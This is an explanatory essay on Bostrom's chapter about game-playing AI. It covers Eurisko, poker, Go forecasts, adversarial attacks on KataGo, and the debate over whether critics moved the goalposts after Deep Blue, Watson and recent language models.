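Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships. In a typical exchange of fire, a human opponent sank about 15 of Eurisko's 96 ships and lost about five, so Eurisko lost 16 percent of its fleet and the opponent lost 25 percent. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own*, most opponents surrendered within minutes, and one resigned without firing a shot. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers then changed the rules in ways that removed most of the fleet's advantages, but Eurisko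 won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

Luck can't plausibly explain both wins. Each tournament had six knockout rounds, so an entrant with an even chance in every round would win one tournament in 64, and two in a row about once in 4,000 attempts. But the wins do not show how much of the credit Eurisko deserves. Lenat reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of computing, threw out rules that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Bostrom quotes this split in an endnote, and it justifies his qualified rating.

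It is less clear that the pair was better than the best human players could have been. Nearly all the other entrants used the same kind of fleet, so Eurisko may have beaten a field that had not yet explored the game. Much of the evidence also comes from Lenat. *Found*, a post on a forum about old computers, reports that the source code of his earlier program AM has turned up in public archives, possibly along with Eurisko's. If Eurisko's code is there, other people may be able to check how much of the work Eurisko did.

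Eurisko is an awkward example for an argument about narrow AI because it was broader than any other program in the table. Lenat applied it to eight areas, including elementary mathematics, chip design, programming and fleet design for a naval game, although he had to supply the concepts for the game by hand.

### Poker and crosswords since 2014

Poker programs improved quickly after the book appeared. In 2017 Libratus soundly beat four leading professionals at two-player, no-limit Texas hold 'em over more than 120,000 hands, according to Cosmos' *Games that machines now play best*. Two years later Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player tables. Computing its basic strategy took eight days and cost about $144. Bostrom had rated programs slightly below the best players at full tables, which usually seat nine or ten, so even the six-player result does not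 quite cover the form of poker he described.

Bostrom based his "expert level" rating for crosswords on a program called Dr. Fill, which finished in the top quarter of entrants at the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament in 2012. An improved version got the highest score there in 2021.

### The forecast for Go

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A player has far more moves to choose from than in chess, and it is hard to write a formula that scores a position. Alpha-beta search therefore never produced strong play, and in 2001 specialists still expected a program of championship strength to take many decades.

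By 2012 a Go program called Zen had reached the rank of 6 dan in fast games, the level of a very strong amateur. Bostrom estimated that programs were improving by about one dan a year, and wrote that they might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued.

It took about half as long as forecast. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the most successful players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. The match against Ke is the better test of the forecast, because Lee was no longer ranked first in 2016. AlphaGo kept the kind of tree search that Zen used, but added neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. DeepMind trained the networks on human games, then improved them by having the program play itself.

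Bostrom made his forecast conditional on a steady rate of improvement, but the rate rose sharply. He came much closer than the specialists of 2001, but like them he expected progress in Go to be slower than it was. Elsewhere in the chapter he writes that AI researchers had more often underestimated how hard it is to make systems work reliably on real-world tasks, which is the opposite mistake.

### Amateurs against superhuman Go programs

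In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available to the public. Their program won more than 97 percent of the games, even when KataGo had enough computing time to play at a superhuman level. Yet human amateurs could beat the attacking program.

The attacker led KataGo to surround a small group of stones, then surrounded the ring of stones that KataGo had just built. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until too late to save it. People can learn this attack too. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

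KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Wang, Gleave and Pelrine, tested that defense and two others, which were repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

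KataGo is still superhuman in the ordinary sense, because it plays better than the best human players when they play normally, but "superhuman" does not mean that no human can beat it. Several ratings in Bostrom's table are based on a few games against a champion, which are unlikely to reveal a weakness that only strange play exposes. Checkers is the exception, because the proof covers even the strangest replies.

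### From narrow to general-purpose systems

Bostrom wrote that essentially all AI systems then in use were narrow. That was accurate in 2014, but it no longer describes the most prominent systems. In late 2026, a single general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, can write software, prove mathematical theorems, translate between languages and answer questions about a photograph. Its developers do not need a new program for each kind of task, whereas IBM wrote one for chess and another for Jeopardy!

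None of the programs in the table developed into a general-purpose model. General-purpose models are neural networks that first learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and are then trained on conversations and tasks such as programming. Bostrom discussed neural networks in the chapter but declined to rank them above other methods of machine learning. He expected that components of narrow systems, such as classifiers and search algorithms, might be useful in general ones.

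Bostrom's speculation about simple algorithms looks better now than the chess example alone would justify. The way language models learn turned out to be fairly simple. The basic training rule takes one sentence to state, though applying it successfully took vast amounts of data and computing power. But the trained network contains billions of numbers or more, and nobody can fully explain how it produces its answers.

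Bostrom also reported a common view that fully human-level understanding of language is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with human-level general intelligence. On this view, anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult would also have built one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be very close to doing so. Watson's win at a language game doesn't contradict this view, because Watson didn't understand language nearly that well.

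The connection between language and general ability has held up well. The first systems to handle ordinary language fluently also became useful for programming, mathematics and much else. The stronger claim is that a system that understood language as well as an adult would be only a very short step from general ability. This is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether current models understand language that well. If they don't, the claim is still untested. If they do, the remaining step is longer than the claim implies, since models still misread some pictures that people find easy and robots remain clumsy at many household tasks.

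*Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 online guide to the chapter, warned that "human-level" is ambiguous. If the term means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be far better than people at many of them. By that definition, a model that surpasses most experts in mathematics is still below human level if it cannot read a picture as reliably as an ordinary adult.

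## Did critics move the goalposts after each win?

AI researchers have complained since the 1970s that people stop calling an ability intelligence, or AI, once machines have it. They call this the AI effect. The complaint mixes three claims. The mildest is that people relabel solved problems as ordinary computing. A stronger claim is that people redefine intelligence to exclude whatever machines can do. The most serious is that particular critics moved the goalposts by setting a test and then replacing it with a harder one after a machine passed it. Proving this last claim requires statements by the same critic from before and after the machine's success.

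### Where the sayings come from

The complaint is best known from a few sayings, often not in their original wording. Garson O'Toole (2024) dated the main versions in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

| Saying | Credited to | Earliest source in O'Toole's list |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a name for problems that we can't yet solve properly by computer | Bertram Raphael | Donald Michie, 1971 |
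| Critics meet each success with "but that's not thinking" | Pamela McCorduck | McCorduck, 1979 |
| "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | Larry Tesler | Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 |
| "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" | John McCarthy | Bertrand Meyer, 2011 |
| "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" | Larry Tesler | Garry Kasparov, 2017 |

Bostrom took McCarthy's saying from a 2012 article by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. The earliest record O'Toole found is a 2011 obituary, Meyer's *John McCarthy*. Meyer had taken a course from McCarthy and writes that he heard him describe the phenomenon. McCarthy therefore probably said something close to this, but the wording depends on Meyer's memory. Meyer's example is garbage collection (automatically freeing memory that a program no longer needs), which was once advanced AI and is now an ordinary algorithm.

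Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, wrote in *CV*, a page on his website, that the popular version of his saying misquotes him. By his account, he said "intelligence", not "artificial intelligence", in about 1970. His wording is about people's idea of the mind rather than what belongs to a research field. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

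McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote of "a chorus of critics". But different critics may have objected each time. A philosopher who never thought checkers required intelligence has not changed standards by dismissing a checkers program.

The relabeling of solved problems as something other than AI is well documented, but it is weak evidence of prejudice. If AI means unsolved problems, as Raphael defined it, then solving a problem automatically removes it from the field. O'Toole gives the example of software for algebra and calculus, which researchers moved from AI to the study of algorithms after making great progress on it.

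Sometimes a system's own builders avoided calling it AI. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997), a workshop paper, reports that IBM's website answered that question with "no". The paper adds that IBM seemed to equate AI with simulating human intelligence, which Deep Blue did not attempt.

Companies now readily call working software "AI". The linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects that the term lumps together chess programs, translation software, recommendation systems and chatbots, partly as a marketing pitch. McCarthy's saying no longer holds for the label, though it may still hold for what people count as intelligence.

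### What people expected from a chess champion

In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have" penetrated to "the core of human intellectual endeavor." Most retellings are less cautious. In 1957, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

Simon stood by the test. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, he told the New York Times that he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking" (Spokesman-Review, *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*). He admitted that he had expected chess programs to succeed by choosing carefully what to examine, and that brute force had mattered much more. But he argued that Deep Blue and people both use some of each method, in different proportions.

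The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the most explicit forecast in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that there would be no chess programs that could beat anyone. Programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people. One might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

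Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, was apparently more confident. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he wrote in 1992 that formidable chess computers would always be science fiction. If that paraphrase is fair, Deep Blue's victory five years later proved him wrong.

### How they reacted to Deep Blue

In the same 1996 story, Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He had once considered chess a creative pursuit, like music and literature, but said that ten years of progress in computer chess had changed his mind.

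He said this 15 months before Kasparov lost the 1997 match, so although it looks like moving the goalposts, it was not a response to that defeat. He also said he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level. He didn't later explain that away. In a 2023 interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said that recent language models had overturned his belief that machines with human-level intelligence were very far off.

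Hofstadter also had an older reason for being unimpressed. He wanted AI to explain the human mind, and a program could win every game without doing that. In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says we learn nothing from Deep Blue's strength about how people play chess.

The best-known defense of Deep Blue is Drew McDermott's *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, compared people who deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess to someone who denies that airplanes fly because their wings don't flap. People often quote this line without the rest of the article. McDermott also wrote that Deep Blue was "not actually intelligent", because it could not recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He concluded that it was "a little bit" intelligent.

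He was responding to the argument that Deep Blue can't be intelligent because it searches "blindly". He replied that any real explanation of intelligence must build it from steps that are not themselves intelligent, presumably like those that neurons carry out. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position with 10,000 others seen before. The grandmaster is unaware of the comparison, so the right move seems to come from insight. A computer that made the same comparison would look mechanical only because we could watch it work.

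Hofstadter used the same image to reach a different conclusion. He said that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He compared thinking to flapping, which is one mechanism among several, whereas McDermott compared it to flying, which different mechanisms can achieve. They agreed about what Deep Blue did and how narrow it was, but disagreed about whether "thinking" means a result or a particular way of achieving it.

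McCarthy, who supposedly complained that nobody calls successful programs AI, also criticized Deep Blue. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review published weeks after the match, he wrote that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, and that this showed how poorly researchers understood intelligence. He compared computer chess to genetics if scientists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

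McCarthy pointed out that people analyze parts of a complicated position separately, while chess programs treated the board as a whole. He imagined a board four times as wide, on which people would play almost as well as usual but programs like Deep Blue could not search deeply. He also proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing. He had already made the fruit-fly complaint in a 1990 essay, so he did not invent this standard after a machine won.

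### How they reacted to Watson

The philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue in 1996 by comparing it to a pocket calculator. In 2011 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Watson understood nothing, not even that it had won. Warthen's *Just FYI* reproduces the core of his argument. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English instruction book for manipulating them. By following the book, he gives perfect answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. He concludes that a computer can't understand either, because it also has only symbols and rules.

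Many philosophers reject this argument, commonly replying that the whole system of person, book and symbols understands, even if the person does not. But Searle did not move the goalposts. He introduced the argument in 1980, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, and it already assumed a machine whose answers were perfect. A program that won a quiz while making mistakes could not refute his position, and the weakness of that position is that no performance could count against it.

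It is harder to say whether Dreyfus moved the goalposts. In *Watson Still Can't Think*, Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) called Watson's victory impressive but denied that it showed thought. Dreyfus had argued for decades that human understanding can't be reduced to rules, so his standard, too, predated Watson. But if he did predict that computers would never play formidable chess, the failure of that prediction should have made him less confident in the views behind it.

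Boris Katz, an MIT researcher who worked on question answering, gave a weaker reason in MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011). He said that mistakes such as answering "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities" showed that Watson was not capable of anything like human cognition. The Toronto answer does show that Watson lacked a piece of common sense, but people make foolish mistakes too, and a version of Watson that avoided this one would still not have had a human mind.

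### The case for bias

The best argument for bias is that the revisions nearly always go in one direction. When a machine masters a task, people lower their opinion of the task, not of the human players. Hofstadter said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker despite Deep Blue's success. So the same move counted as evidence of deep thought when Kasparov played it but not when Deep Blue did.

Some observers at the time expected the standard to change. In a 1996 story, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued after Deep Blue's win that the true test was creativity, such as writing fiction. Programs have since mastered Go, and language models write stories, but neither achievement ended the argument over what the test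 should be.

People also have a motive to move the goalposts. In a short essay on the website Edge, McCorduck argues that the definition of thinking is social, not scientific, and that a generation of Western intellectuals resisted thinking machines because they took their identity mainly from their intelligence. She adds that most people, like machines, don't think like Einstein.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a version of this idea in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023 as *The AI Effect*. Participants first rated how capable humans and AI were of 20 traits. They rated humans higher on all of them, but the gap was small for some, such as using logic or language, and large for others, such as having a personality or beliefs.

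According to Stanford's business school, the main experiment had about 800 participants. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. All of them then rated how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that machines seemed to lack, including personality, morality and relationships. Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to rule out other explanations.

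These results show that news about AI can change people's picture of human nature in the direction Tesler described. But the participants rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Some may also have taken "essential" to mean "distinctive", and it is reasonable to find logic less distinctive of people after learning that machines can use it. No one in the experiment set a test and then abandoned it. The participants gave their ratings after reading a single article, and SPSP, a society of social psychologists, asks whether people who use AI every day still react this way.

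### The case for learning

The critics' defenders reply that the link between chess and general intelligence was a hypothesis that Deep Blue refuted. Before computers, every strong chess player was a person who could also hold a conversation, learn a trade and find the way home. Nobody had seen chess skill without these other abilities, so it was natural to think that chess required them.

Hofstadter's forecast shows why it was reasonable to give up the hypothesis. He had said that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. After 1997 he could either credit Deep Blue with general intelligence or admit that he had been wrong about chess. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry or anything else, so only the second made sense. He changed his view of what chess could reveal about general intelligence, but kept the same idea of what general intelligence was.

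François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, explained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) why the same performance can mean different things in a person and a machine. He distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have learned it using abilities that also serve for other things. A machine can get its skill from its programmers, as Deep Blue got its thousands of features and prepared openings, or from more practice than any person could do, as AlphaZero did by playing about 44 million games against itself.

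Chollet's definition of intelligence answers the charge of a double standard over Kasparov and Deep Blue. He published it 22 years after the match, but McDermott had already expressed the idea behind it in 1997, when he wrote that intelligence seemed to lie mainly in breadth, meaning creative responses to many different kinds of situation.

In *Intelligence at any price?* (2023), Mihai Nadin, who studies computing and human anticipation, doubts that anyone can say whether general AI is a moving target while the definition of AI is so vague. He proposes judging machines by the energy and data they need as well as by their results, a standard on which Deep Blue would do badly.

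Later chess programs would meet Nadin's criterion, which penalizes waste. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's average of 126 million. A phone uses a few watts and a human brain about 20, so judged by energy alone, the phone would have been a more intelligent chess player than a grandmaster, even though the program could not have discussed the game. Chollet's criterion better explains what chess programs lack.

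### Tests that can only count against machines

There is a good objection to all this. If critics discard a test only after a machine passes it, the test can never count in a machine's favor. Probability theory makes the objection precise. Suppose that before a match, a critic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a program has general intelligence and a 25 percent chance that it will win. If it loses, the critic will lower the estimate of 20 percent to 5 percent. To be consistent, the critic's possible later estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average out to the present one. If *x* is the estimate after a win, then

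0.25 × *x* + 0.75 × 5% = 20%,

which makes *x* 65 percent. A critic who would treat a loss as evidence against the machine has to treat a win as evidence for it.

A critic may still be unimpressed after examining how the program works, because that is separate evidence from the match result. But Deep Blue's general method was public before it played Kasparov. Anyone who thought the method settled the question should have said in advance that neither a win nor a loss would prove anything, as Searle did and Hofstadter nearly did.

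The computer scientist Ernest Davis did not move the goalposts. His *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, concedes that Deep Blue had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's forecast. Davis then argues that Kasparov's victory proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. He also says that the essential point would stand even if the next program overcame this human advantage. Davis may well have been right about the value of abstract thought, but he could not consistently use Kasparov's win as proof if a loss would not have counted against his view.

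### The dispute since 2025

General-purpose models have weakened the complaint that AI is too narrow, which was the best reason for discounting Deep Blue. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman. That is plausible, but they might have changed their minds after using one for a month.

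In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that after five-minute conversations, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a humanlike character. Searle had rejected such tests in 1980, so he did not move the goalposts, but anyone who accepted Turing's test until 2025 and then dropped it without a new argument did.

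In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that "the evidence is clear" that AI already has human-level intelligence. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) replies that their arguments beg the question, because one must first settle what intelligence is and how anyone could know that a machine has it. This demand is not new, since it is at least as old as Searle's argument. It also has the same drawback as Searle's position, which is that it is unclear what a machine could do to meet it.

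Other proposed standards are too high. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore discusses the demand that a system trained only on knowledge up to Isaac Newton's time should rediscover three centuries of later physics. The newspaper objects that this goal is so vague and shifting that any success "will always seem provisional". A system that passed would be astonishing, but no individual person could pass, so a failure would not show whether a machine has reached human level.

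Chollet's own tests are the best-documented case of a standard that keeps changing. In the original ARC test, which he published in 2019, the test-taker sees a few examples of colored grids changed by a hidden rule and has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to need little prior knowledge, so that practice and built-in skill help less than in chess. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent using a very large amount of computing power.

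A harder version followed within months, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that o3 scored 3 percent on it. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive environments without instructions, so players must discover the goal. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

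By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The perfect score came in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard one. The difference matters under Chollet's definition because help from the setup is not the model's own ability to learn. But even 70.3 percent is a very large rise in eight months on a test designed to resist narrow skill like Deep Blue's.

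Chollet has a better defense than most against the charge of moving the goalposts. His 2019 paper listed weaknesses of the first test, and his organization previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when models still did badly on ARC-AGI-2. He also set a condition for stopping. In December 2024 he wrote that general AI will have arrived when no one can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He published this condition together with o3's high score, too late for the first test but before both of the later ones. Models have not yet met it, since they still make mistakes with simple pictures.
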